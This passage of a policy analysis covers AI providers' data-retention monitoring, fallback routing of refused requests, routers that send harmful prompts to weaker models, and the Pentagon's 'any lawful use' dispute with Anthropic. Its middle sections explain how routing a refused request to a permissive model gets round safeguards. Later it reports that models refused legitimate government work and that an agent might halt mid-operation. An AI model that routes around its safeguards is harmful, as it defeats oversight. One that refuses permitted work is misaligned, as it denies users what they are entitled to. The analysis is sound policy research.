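Anthropic still imposes the retention condition and has extended it to each new model in this class, including Fable 5.2 on November 9. By default, customers on every platform must accept at least 30 days' retention.

EFS opened as a public beta on November 23. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that EFS works on Anthropic's own platform, Bedrock and Google's cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. On Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays in that company's environment. If the system detects a possible threat, it creates a Safety Case, an alert that contains no prompts or responses. According to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the customer's security team then reviews the flagged conversations and reports back to Anthropic.

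Anthropic also offers eligible customers temporary zero data retention for Fable 5.2 while they move to EFS. AWS has set the exemption for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 to end on December 31. It then plans to resume keeping all traffic to those models for up to 30 days, though eligible customers could use EFS to hold the records themselves. Repeated extensions would make the exemption look increasingly permanent.

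### A weaker safeguard or the same monitoring elsewhere

*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) treats the change as a retreat, while The Stack emphasises that customers must still store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor. Both readings are reasonable, because EFS is stricter than the terms these customers had before June but in some ways weaker than what Anthropic first demanded.

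Before June, safety systems checked each request from a customer with zero data retention separately. EFS adds a search across requests, while the usage policy and the checks on individual requests still apply. EFS may also work better than Anthropic's original arrangement in some cases. For example, a bank has a strong reason to stop a thief from using an employee's account or an AI agent from accessing a database without permission, and it is probably better placed than Anthropic to recognise when either has happened.

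That incentive disappears if the customer is responsible for the misuse. An alert about a manager's project might go to a security team that reports to the same manager. Anthropic can still act on what its other safeguards detect, but it has to rely more on the customer's account of what happened. The risk may be small among banks and hospitals, but this is still weaker than review by an outsider.

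EFS may also be worse at detecting attacks spread across several customers. Anthropic originally said it needed retention partly to compare activity across accounts. Pogorelec describes an operation, documented by Anthropic, that targeted about 50 organisations. If each customer keeps its records in separate storage, the software may not be able to compare them. If an attacker uses one account on Bedrock and another on Google's cloud, neither cloud company has all the records. Anthropic has published few technical details, so it is unclear how much of this problem it has solved.

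The privacy gain from EFS is also smaller than that from zero data retention, although Anthropic promises "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)" in *Made with Fable 5.1*. EFS keeps conversations in the customer's storage, where they could be stolen or demanded in court, whereas zero data retention leaves none stored. Automated systems also have to read the text to search it, even if no Anthropic employee can.

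The temporary exemption is a much clearer weakening than EFS itself. From September, eligible customers could use Anthropic's most capable models without the stored records that Anthropic had called essential weeks earlier. Anthropic could reasonably argue that these customers posed less risk than most. But approving a customer doesn't stop criminals who steal that customer's credentials, and some of the misuse Anthropic worried about involved credentials stolen from this kind of customer.

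### Market power, and whether the rule could be kept separate

In Bradford's terms, Anthropic had enough market power to impose its rule on intermediaries, but not on every customer. AWS changed a central promise about Bedrock to offer Fable 5, and Google, Microsoft and GitHub also accepted the condition. Regulated customers could instead choose OpenAI or stay with Opus 4.8, which Anthropic still offered without retention. A provider that puts a strict condition on its newest model may therefore lose sales of that model to its own older models, as well as to competitors.

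The case also counts against the prediction that rules about records will spread more easily than rules about content. Bedrock attached the condition to individual models, and GitHub gave administrators a switch. Even on Azure, where the retention setting covered a whole subscription, customers could open a second subscription.

Intermediaries partly decide how easily a provider's rule can be limited to that provider's models. Bedrock serves many customers who do not use Claude and whose contracts may depend on zero data retention. Applying Anthropic's condition to all of them would have cost far more than building a setting for each model. Intermediaries will probably make the same choice whenever one provider's rule would upset customers who don't use that provider's models. A smaller intermediary with less money for engineering might instead apply the rule to everyone or drop the model.

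AWS's new settings could still help strict conditions spread later. Bedrock now has a standard way for providers to require human review and for customers to consent to it. Another provider could impose the same requirement with little extra work for AWS, but it would have to persuade customers to accept it.

OpenAI's terms on Bedrock resemble Fable 5's mainly in the 30-day maximum for keeping data, though they might look like an early example. For Fable 5, AWS normally keeps all traffic, and its staff may review what a classifier flags. For OpenAI's proprietary models, AWS keeps only flagged traffic, for up to 30 days and only for automated checks, and eligible customers can ask for zero data retention.

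This difference matters for the attacks Anthropic had in mind. If each step of an attack looks harmless, the classifier flags nothing and AWS keeps no OpenAI records to compare. AWS doesn't say when it introduced OpenAI's terms, and it may prefer one time limit for both providers. The shared 30-day limit is therefore more likely a coincidence, or a convenience for AWS, than a sign that OpenAI adopted Anthropic's condition.

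Anthropic's EFS and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing provide better evidence of convergence. Anthropic first required customers to give up zero data retention, then let them hold the records themselves. OpenAI kept its promise of zero data retention but planned to add monitoring across interactions. Both arrived at a design that automatically searches records the customer can control and has the customer investigate alerts. The companies faced the same kind of attack and similar demands from business customers, which explains the resemblance better than Bedrock's sale of both companies' models.

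## When refused requests and customers move to a more permissive model

Software can automatically resend a failed or refused request to another model, which developers call *fallback*. Nobody has to decide to move the request, whereas a bank that disliked Anthropic's retention terms could take its work to another provider only if someone there decided to. Customers can also avoid refusals by choosing a permissive model from the start. Either way, the strict provider's rule still applies to its own model, but another model does the prohibited work.

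### Resending a refused request

Fallback exists mainly to keep software running. Providers have outages and limit how many requests a customer can send. A company with a customer-service chatbot would rather get an answer from its second-choice model than show people an error message. OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* explains that a developer lists models in order of preference, and if the first returns an error, OpenRouter tries the next. OpenRouter charges for the model that finally answers and names it in the response.

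By default, any error can cause OpenRouter to move a request to another model. OpenRouter counts *moderation flags* as errors, along with outages, rate limits and prompts that are too long for the model. A filter raises a moderation flag when it judges that a request breaks the content rules.

A flagged request moves to another model only if the developer has named fallback models, and the developer can choose equally strict ones. But if the list includes a permissive model, the request can keep moving until it reaches that model. A use is therefore reliably unavailable only if every model on the list refuses it, just as under pass-through it is reliably unavailable only if every provider prohibits it. With fallbacks, however, users don't have to find the permissive model themselves, and someone using an app built on OpenRouter may never learn that the first model declined.

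A permissive fallback can also lower the standard when no model has refused anything. If the strict model is down, its requests go to the next model on the list, including those the strict model would have refused.

Fallback works only on refusals that the software recognises. A filter can return an error, which prompts the software to send the request to another model. But a model trained to decline usually does so in ordinary text, which the software may treat as a completed answer. In that case, it doesn't send the request on.

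Suppose a strict model declines 100 requests, 40 through a filter that returns errors and 60 in ordinary sentences, and the next model on the list would answer all of them. Only the 40 that return errors pass to the next model automatically. If the provider refused all 100 through its filter, all 100 would pass. The form of a refusal can therefore change the effective standard even when the provider's policy and refusal rate stay the same. Refusing in ordinary sentences is weak protection, though, because the user can still take the question to another model by hand.

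When one of Anthropic's classifiers stops a request, the customer receives a response labeled as a refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes this as "a normal response, not an error" and warns developers that monitoring based on error rates will miss it. An intermediary has to check for the label to act on these refusals. OpenRouter lists moderation refusals among the triggers for fallback on requests in Anthropic's format, so it apparently checks for the label, at least on those requests.

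### Anthropic's fallback to a weaker model

Anthropic also resends refused requests, but only to its own models. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation* (using one model's outputs to train a competing model). If a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice.

Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions. On launch day, however, *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) observed that the guardrails triggered often enough for Anthropic to have built new mechanisms into its API. Both can be true because refusals fall unevenly across users. Anthropic initially diverted most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biologist would have met the fallback far more often than an accountant.

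Anthropic lets a weaker model answer because the classifiers are meant to prevent *uplift*, which is help with causing serious harm that a person could not have got elsewhere, for example from a search engine. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Opus 5, which now handles flagged biology requests, is less capable in biology and so can't help a malicious user as much. The switch makes little difference to a student who asks how a virus enters a cell, but it gives someone who wants to design a virus a model that is worse at the task and has its own safeguards.

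Anthropic has since applied the same approach to models below Fable. The table combines two Anthropic articles, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Model the user chose | Flagged cybersecurity request | Flagged biology request |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 or 5.1 | Opus 4.8 may answer | Opus 5 may answer |
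| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 may answer | Opus 5 may answer |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 may answer | No fallback; safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.8 |

Anthropic matches its biology safeguards to each model's abilities. It judged that Opus 5 was not good enough at long research projects to pose the same risk as Fable 5, so Opus 5 has no biology fallback. Opus 5.5 is more capable, so Anthropic gave it biology classifiers similar to Fable's. For cybersecurity requests, if Opus 4.8 also blocks the request, the user gets no answer, although people doing legitimate defensive work can apply for looser safeguards.

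Anthropic recommends no fallback model when a user tries to make a model reproduce its internal reasoning, and Opus 5 and 5.5 block such requests. Anthropic doesn't explain why it treats these requests differently, but a weaker model's reasoning could still help a competitor train its own model, so switching models would not solve the problem.

Developers who use Anthropic's API have to turn fallback on. They can accept the model Anthropic recommends for each category or name up to three from its permitted list. Only a classifier's refusal triggers the switch, not an outage or rate limit. To disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, Anthropic also charges for some refusals even if the model has written nothing. It charges in categories where it finds few false positives, including biology, but not in cybersecurity.

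### When each design is safe

Anthropic's design is safe if the weaker model can't do the harm or has safeguards that would stop it. That is plausible for designing a virus or breaking into a well-defended network. The design would not work for a threatening letter, which an old model can write about as well as a new one. To prevent that kind of harm, a provider has to refuse the request on all its models.

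The provider also has to judge the weaker model's abilities correctly, and Anthropic's published evidence on this is incomplete. In its launch tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks. But Anthropic turned off the fallback to Opus 4.8 and didn't try to evade the safeguards, so the tests don't show how much a determined attacker could achieve with the answers Opus 4.8 gives instead.

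OpenRouter's design is safe if every model on the customer's list is at least as strict as the first about dangerous requests, or if the more permissive models can't carry them out. An employer might list three models it has approved for the same work, and fallback among those would mostly just prevent interruptions. The risk comes when a permissive, capable model follows a strict one, and OpenRouter applies the same default rule to both kinds of list.

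An intermediary could keep most of the benefit of rerouting by treating outages and refusals differently. After an outage, it would send the request to the next model, but after a refusal it would do so only if the first provider had approved that model for that category of request. Some legitimate requests would then go unanswered, and a customer might reasonably want to try those on another model. The intermediary would have to decide whether avoiding that inconvenience was worth rerouting every refused request.

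When someone uses Claude through OpenRouter, OpenRouter accepts fallback lists in Anthropic's format but resends requests itself instead of using Anthropic's feature. It therefore doesn't apply Anthropic's recommendations about which model should answer each category of request, and it can switch models because of a rate limit as well as a refusal. A developer who moves an application from Anthropic's service to OpenRouter could easily overlook these differences. Anthropic can restrict substitutes on its own service, but it can't stop a customer from sending a refused request to another company.

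### Routers that choose before any model refuses

An *automatic router* is software that reads each request and picks a model for it, usually to get a good answer at the lowest cost. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites FrugalGPT, a system that matched the best model's performance while cutting costs by up to 98%. With such a router, a strict model may never receive a harmful request.

*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) tested where routers send harmful requests. The routers chose between GPT-4o, a capable model with strong safety filters, and a small Mistral model that users could easily trick into giving harmful answers. They sent most of the prompts from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts, to the Mistral model and only a few to GPT-4o. The researchers had another language model judge the answers and concluded that sending requests to weaker models reduces costs but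 makes attacks succeed more often.

This probably happens because a router estimates how difficult a request is, and a short harmful question can look easy. Both models are now old, so the study is a poor guide to the size of the effect today. But the same thing could happen wherever a router chooses models based on cost and difficulty but not risk.

Developers could instead build routers that send risky requests to the most careful model, but it may be hard to tell whether such a router works. *False Floors* (2026) argues that evaluations of safety routing become unreliable under distribution shift, when the requests a system receives differ from those in the test.

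### Customers who start with a permissive model

Much of the evidence on what customers choose for themselves comes from the study of OpenRouter by Aubakirova and colleagues, which covers more than 100 trillion tokens. The researchers could not read any prompts or answers, but they had metadata such as which model a customer used and how long the answer was. To find out what people used the models for, they relied on topic labels that OpenRouter had assigned to about 0.25% of prompts and responses using a Google text classifier. The labels begin in May 2025, so they cover only about half of the study's main period.

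By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens. Roughly 52% of those tokens went to roleplay, in which the model plays a character in a game, story or conversation. Programming was the second-largest use, at 15% to 20%.

Roleplay also moved toward open-weight models during 2025. Proprietary models' share of roleplay tokens fell from about 70% in May to about 42% late in the year. The share for open-weight models from outside China rose from 22% to 43%, which left about 15% for Chinese open-weight models, up from 8%.

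Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that people use open-weight models for roleplay partly because these models are "often less constrained by content filters". That is plausible, but strict providers also allow much of what counts as roleplay. Across open and proprietary models, nearly 60% of roleplay tokens were labeled as role-playing games and 15.4% as adult content. If roleplay on open-weight models had the same mix, adult content would make up about 8% of all their tokens. The true share could be higher, because people who want explicit material have more reason to choose an open-weight model.

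### Price, users and labels

Price could explain much of this pattern. Roleplay cost no more than the median of $0.73 per million tokens, and hobbyists are sensitive to cost. Two popular Claude models cost almost $2 per million tokens, while a popular DeepSeek model cost about 39 cents. Someone writing a long fantasy story could choose DeepSeek for its price without ever having had a request refused.

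Aubakirova and colleagues found that models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5% to 0.7% more. But they compared models of very different quality, so their result can't show how customers would respond if one model became cheaper.

More recent figures suggest that price matters a great deal. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that the average price per token fell by 83% between a week in early January and one in mid-November. OpenRouter's measure of price sensitivity was 5.5 in the second quarter and 1.2 in the fourth. At 1, a fall in price leaves total spending unchanged, and at higher values spending rises. These figures don't isolate the effect of price either, since the average also falls when customers switch to cheaper models. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* also attributes a significant share of open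 models' growth to their performance for the price, alongside privacy and control.

OpenRouter's users are also unusual. People who want roleplay that the large consumer apps restrict have a particular reason to use an aggregator, which would raise roleplay's share of use there. But many people run small open-weight models on their own computers, and OpenRouter has no record of that use.

The labels add more uncertainty. OpenRouter classified text only from users who had agreed to share data in return for a discount, and people writing explicit material may have been less willing to agree. The classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, so it could miss a story that became explicit later. One version of the study counts Google's adult category as part of roleplay, while the web version by Aubakirova and colleagues lists it separately. Both nevertheless report that adult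 content made up 15.4% of roleplay.

The study therefore provides modest evidence that looser filters attract some customers. A better test would compare models with similar prices and quality but different filters, or follow the same customers before and after a provider changed its rules. It would also need to cover more than adult content. The study's categories don't separate malware from other programming, so they can't show whether people who want help with cyberattacks also switch to models with looser filters.

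### What the growth since 2025 involves

Open-weight models have since taken a much larger share. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) put them at 69.1% of the tokens that OpenRouter attributed to named models in a recent week. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports a 56% share in August on a similar service, Vercel's AI Gateway, where the average price per token fell by 23.2%. *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week ending November 22, about 111 trillion of them from the six Chinese models among the nine most used.

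These totals don't separate roleplay from other uses, which probably account for much of the growth. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming rose from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year. OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, told Dataconomy that Chinese open-weight models were "disproportionately heavy in agentic flows run by U.S. firms". Agentic flows use software to carry out tasks in many steps.

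A company running coding agents presumably chooses a model mainly for price and performance. When it switches to a cheaper model, that model's rules also apply, and they may be looser. The most permissive models in a catalogue can therefore gain a large share of the traffic even if few customers care how permissive they are.

Businesses also tend to add providers instead of replacing them. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that 11% of enterprise teams changed providers in the past year, while 66% moved to a newer model from a provider they already used. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that apps on OpenRouter commonly used several models at once, and that some new models mainly attracted new users while others drew users from competitors.

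Adding a permissive provider changes the effective safety standard about as much as switching to one, because the customer can then send it whatever the strict provider refuses. But when a customer adds a provider instead of switching, the strict provider may lose only the refused requests rather than all of the customer's business, so it has much less reason to relax its rules.

Strict rules do not seem to have put off many businesses so far. Anthropic had the longest list of prohibitions in Klyman's comparison, yet its share of enterprise spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%, according to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*. The policy did not prevent that growth, although businesses may have chosen Anthropic's Claude for its coding ability without considering the policy.

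### Whether providers have loosened their rules on adult content

If losing customers pushes providers to relax their rules, they may well start with adult content, because demand for it is substantial and almost any model can produce it. Yet three of the providers discussed earlier have kept or tightened their rules.

Anthropic's policy of November 2026 still prohibits erotic chat, but the company had little roleplay business to win back. Programming and technology made up more than 80% of Claude's use on OpenRouter in 2025, and roleplay was a small part of the rest.

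DeepSeek's terms of March 2026 still prohibit sexual chatbots. But roleplay, casual chat and other entertainment often accounted for more than two-thirds of its models' tokens on OpenRouter in 2025. Other companies can host its open-weight models without imposing its terms, so DeepSeek didn't have to relax them to attract this use.

xAI tightened its written rules between January 2025 and August 2026. But as Grok's explicit companion characters show, a provider could compete for these customers through what its products allow, without changing its policy.

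OpenAI is the most plausible case of a provider responding to competition, because its November 2026 policy has no general ban on sexual content for adults. The policy alone doesn't show whether losing customers influenced that choice. On OpenRouter, roleplay and casual chat fell sharply as a share of OpenAI's use during 2025. Users might have left for more permissive models, or programming use might have grown faster.

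Strict providers may lose too little revenue to feel much pressure to relax their rules. In its first report on open-source AI, published in 2026, Mozilla estimated that open models handled about a third of AI use but earned only 4% of the revenue. A strict provider that relaxed its rules to win back roleplay users would be competing for some of the lowest-paying customers, and it would risk an investigation like the one xAI faced over Grok's sexualised images.

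## When a large buyer requires one standard from every provider

Customers who switch to a permissive model change the rules only for their own work, but a very large buyer can demand the same terms from every provider and drop any that refuses. In 2026 the US military demanded the right to use AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two limits, and the government tried to bar it from all federal work. The agency that buys technology for civilian departments started with similar wording but settled for a milder clause.

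### The demand for "any lawful use"

In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed contracts with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million over two years. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, later said it had signed the contracts "without a lot of specificity", according to Washington Technology's *The Pentagon says it's getting its AI providers on 'the same baseline'*.

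Anthropic already had looser rules for the department than for other customers. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a military usage policy that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The policy still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, the use of weapons that attack without a person making the decision). In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to the GenAI.mil portal, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept those two.

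In a memo on AI strategy dated January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services (Tillipman 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*). He also told them to "utilize models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks this requirement covers technical safeguards as well as contract terms. On this reading, a model trained to refuse a lawful military request would not meet the requirement, even if its provider's contract allowed the request.

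This is an override clause applied to every supplier at once. The resulting standard can be looser than the lowest common denominator, because even a prohibition that all four companies share no longer applies unless it is also in law.

In February, Michael said he wanted all four companies at "the same baseline" and named Anthropic as the only holdout. The department was bargaining with each company separately and could go ahead without any one of them. If it had needed unanimous consent to a common policy, Anthropic could have blocked that policy, as one fleet can block a fishing treaty under Underdal's law.

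Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported that the other three companies' models were available on unclassified military systems with their ordinary safeguards lifted. xAI had reportedly accepted "all lawful use" for classified work too, while OpenAI and Google were still negotiating. Claude was the only one of the four models in use on classified systems, through the contractor Palantir.

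### Anthropic's refusal and the government's response

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. According to Anthropic, whose account the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses".

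Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the department's partners from working with it. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for the military. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal designation in early March was narrower, excluding Anthropic from supplying national security systems directly or as a subcontractor. The department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's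 products.

The talks continued after Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

### Lawful command and the halted agent

The department's main argument is that Congress and the courts set limits on the armed forces, and a supplier that adds its own limits takes part in decisions nobody elected it to make. The argument is stronger with several suppliers, because a command using four companies' models under four policies would have to remember which company prohibited what, possibly in the middle of an operation.

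Michael also made a practical argument, describing an "extremely dangerous" case in which an AI agent stops working during military use because of a safeguard its developer built in. He told the court that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to either prohibition.

A model can refuse legitimate government work. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. But the military used a separate version, Claude Gov, whose monitoring could record a risk score but not block anything. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. An agent might still stop because of its training, and the military's tests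 before deployment would catch some of these refusals but perhaps not all. The evidence gives much less support to the fear that Anthropic would intervene during a battle.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each of its two limits. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, information about a person's movements, purchases and contacts may be lawful to hold in separate places, but it becomes far more intrusive once software combines it for millions of people. A standard of "any lawful use" gives the least protection where the law is out of date.

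Amodei accepted that the department, and not private companies, makes military decisions. He also offered several times to help it move to another supplier.

Both of Anthropic's reasons have weaknesses. The department tests models itself and could decide when one is ready for a weapon, although a developer probably knows more about how its model fails. If surveillance law has gaps, a company's contract is a poor way to fill them, because it covers one model and lasts only as long as the company and the buyer want it to. Tillipman concludes that Congress and the courts should settle these questions. Until they do, removing the contractual limit leaves any gaps in the law unfilled.

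### OpenAI's attempt to keep limits by technical means

Hours after Hegseth announced the designation, OpenAI announced its own agreement. The terms it disclosed allow "any lawful use" and refer to existing law and department policy on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which OpenAI says apply as they stood at the time. Employees of OpenAI and Google protested, and some users began a boycott. On March 2, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published an amendment barring anyone from "intentionally" using the system to spy on Americans at home, consistent with applicable laws. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

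Tillipman points out two problems with this wording. Because the limits refer to the law, the government interprets them first, and often nobody else does until much later. The word "intentionally" may also exempt information about Americans that a system collects while doing something else.

OpenAI relies more on what it calls its safety stack. It says that staff with security clearances are involved and that its models run only in the cloud, where it controls access, monitors use and can update its classifiers. If so, OpenAI could block a prohibited use as it happened, which a contract cannot do.

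| | Anthropic's military terms | OpenAI's disclosed terms |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Explicit ban on mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, consistent with existing law |
| Autonomous weapons | Explicit ban on lethal autonomous warfare | Limits set by law and department policy |
| Control after deployment | Cannot see prompts, intervene or shut the model down | Says it can monitor use and run classifiers |

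The company with the stricter written policy therefore had less power to enforce it. OpenAI's safeguards could produce the stricter standard in practice for some uses, but outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI has not published the full agreement.

OpenAI's arrangement is also relevant to Michael's example of the halted agent. If OpenAI's description is right, the department rejected Anthropic, which could not interrupt its models, and accepted OpenAI, which could. That suggests the department's objection to Anthropic was more about who decides than about the technical risk.

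It is also unclear whether OpenAI could use this control. If its classifiers blocked a lawful use, they would conflict with the contract's promise to allow any lawful use, and judging by Hegseth's memo, the department would probably expect the contract to prevail. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". By his account, OpenAI's ability to keep its safeguards would depend on the quality of its models. He hoped they would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", and he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

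### Why the type of contract matters

Tillipman explains that a provider's options after a breach depend on the type of contract. Most federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which lets the government order changes or end a contract for its own convenience. A contractor that objects usually has to keep working and make a claim afterwards, typically for money.

The military also uses *other transaction agreements*, which fall outside that regulation. Anthropic's $200 million agreement was one. The standard disputes procedure doesn't apply to these agreements, so a company has only the rights it negotiated. In a third arrangement, the military gets the model as part of another contractor's product, as it did with Claude through Palantir. The developer's contract may then be with that contractor, and the government may never have signed the developer's usage policy.

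Suppose an analyst uses a model for surveillance that its provider prohibits. Under an ordinary contract, the provider could object and perhaps receive compensation months later. Under an other transaction agreement, the provider could suspend the service if it had bargained for that right. If the model came through a contractor, the provider might only be able to complain to that contractor, which has its own reasons to keep the government happy. In each case, the provider can act only after the surveillance has taken place, and only if it finds out.

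A provider can threaten to withdraw its model, but that may not work either. The Washington Post reported that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

Tillipman observes that OpenAI called its arrangement an agreement, a contract and a deal without specifying its legal form, so outsiders can't tell how enforceable the arrangement's limits are.

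### Two lawsuits over the designation

The government designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic has challenged each in a different court, with opposite results so far.

The case in San Francisco concerns a law that lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because an adversary might sabotage them. Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that a judge blocked the government's measures on March 27. On August 27 the court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had no basis for treating it as a likely saboteur. By then the government had backed away from its argument that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models.

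The second case, in Washington, concerns the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On September 25 a panel of the federal appeals court there upheld the exclusion two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems created a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

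On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse wrote that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Unless it also reverses this ruling, the department can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law, despite the judgment in San Francisco.

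Neither case will decide whether the department may insist on "any lawful use". Even the court that ruled for Anthropic noted that the department is free to choose its AI vendor. A complete victory for Anthropic would limit how severely the government can punish a provider for refusing, but it would not return Claude to military use or restore the company's two prohibitions.

The punishment still matters to providers' other customers. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor might drop them just to avoid tracking which of its projects involve the military. Anthropic would then lose civilian business because of a military dispute, and other providers would have another reason to accept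 the department's terms.

### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use. In March 2026 it published a draft clause for AI purchases, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSAR 552.239-7001). The clause would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and would have overridden any conflicting commercial terms. The law firm Wilson Sonsini concluded that a provider's own limits on lawful government use would probably have no effect. According to Tillipman, the draft would also have prohibited AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of a company's discretionary policies.

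Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* described how the clause could affect an intermediary, such as a 200-employee company that sells the Department of Veterans Affairs a document-analysis tool built on a large provider's model. The company would have to certify that the provider complied with the whole clause, even though it had only clicked to accept the provider's standard terms and had no power to negotiate them.

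Companies objected strongly. GSA's June draft pulled back from the licence for any lawful purpose, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains. That draft drew more than 75 further comments, and the final version took effect on October 19. Will's detailed account of the final version, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), does not mention such a licence, so the final version probably omits it.

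The clause still takes precedence over conflicting company policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. But without the broad licence, that precedence affects usage policies much less. If the clause doesn't cover surveillance, a provider's ban on surveillance doesn't conflict with it and can stay in force. If a provider's terms allowed it to use government data in ways the clause prohibits, the clause would prevail. A precedence rule can therefore loosen or tighten a provider's terms, depending on what the rest of the clause requires.

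One provision reflects the buyer's interest in keeping safeguards. A contractor has seven calendar days to tell the government about any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or that makes its outputs more biased, less truthful or worse in quality. The contractor may still make the change, but an agency that learns of it can suspend use of the model. A provider might also have to report tighter filters if they made the model refuse so much ordinary work that its performance suffered.

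Other provisions could put pressure on a provider's judgement. The government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said this phrase could mean very different things to different people. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) also quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who thought officials still had a little power to coerce vendors, but much less than under the earlier drafts.

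The clause also affects companies that never sign a contract with the government. The June draft covered a model's developers, operators and integrators even if they were not party to the main contract, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). In the final version, the main contractor passes the duties on only to subcontractors that handle government data. It must use its best efforts to vet them, collect their attestations and report a material violation within 72 hours.

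This is easier for a small reseller than guaranteeing a large provider's conduct, but the reseller is still responsible for applying the buyer's rules to every provider whose model processes government data. A reseller with ten providers needs ten sets of attestations. If one provider won't give them, the simplest solution is to leave its models out of the government version of the product.

On October 27, eight days after the clause took effect, GSA announced an expanded agreement with Anthropic that lets agencies buy Claude at a 40% discount with no minimum purchase, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). In February, GSA had removed Claude from its own AI service on the president's orders. The government's civilian buyer was therefore promoting a provider that its military buyer was fighting to exclude. Within eight months,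 Trump's order that every agency stop using Claude had largely lost its effect outside the military, so any ratchet here has not held for civilian agencies.

### Buyers that set stricter common rules

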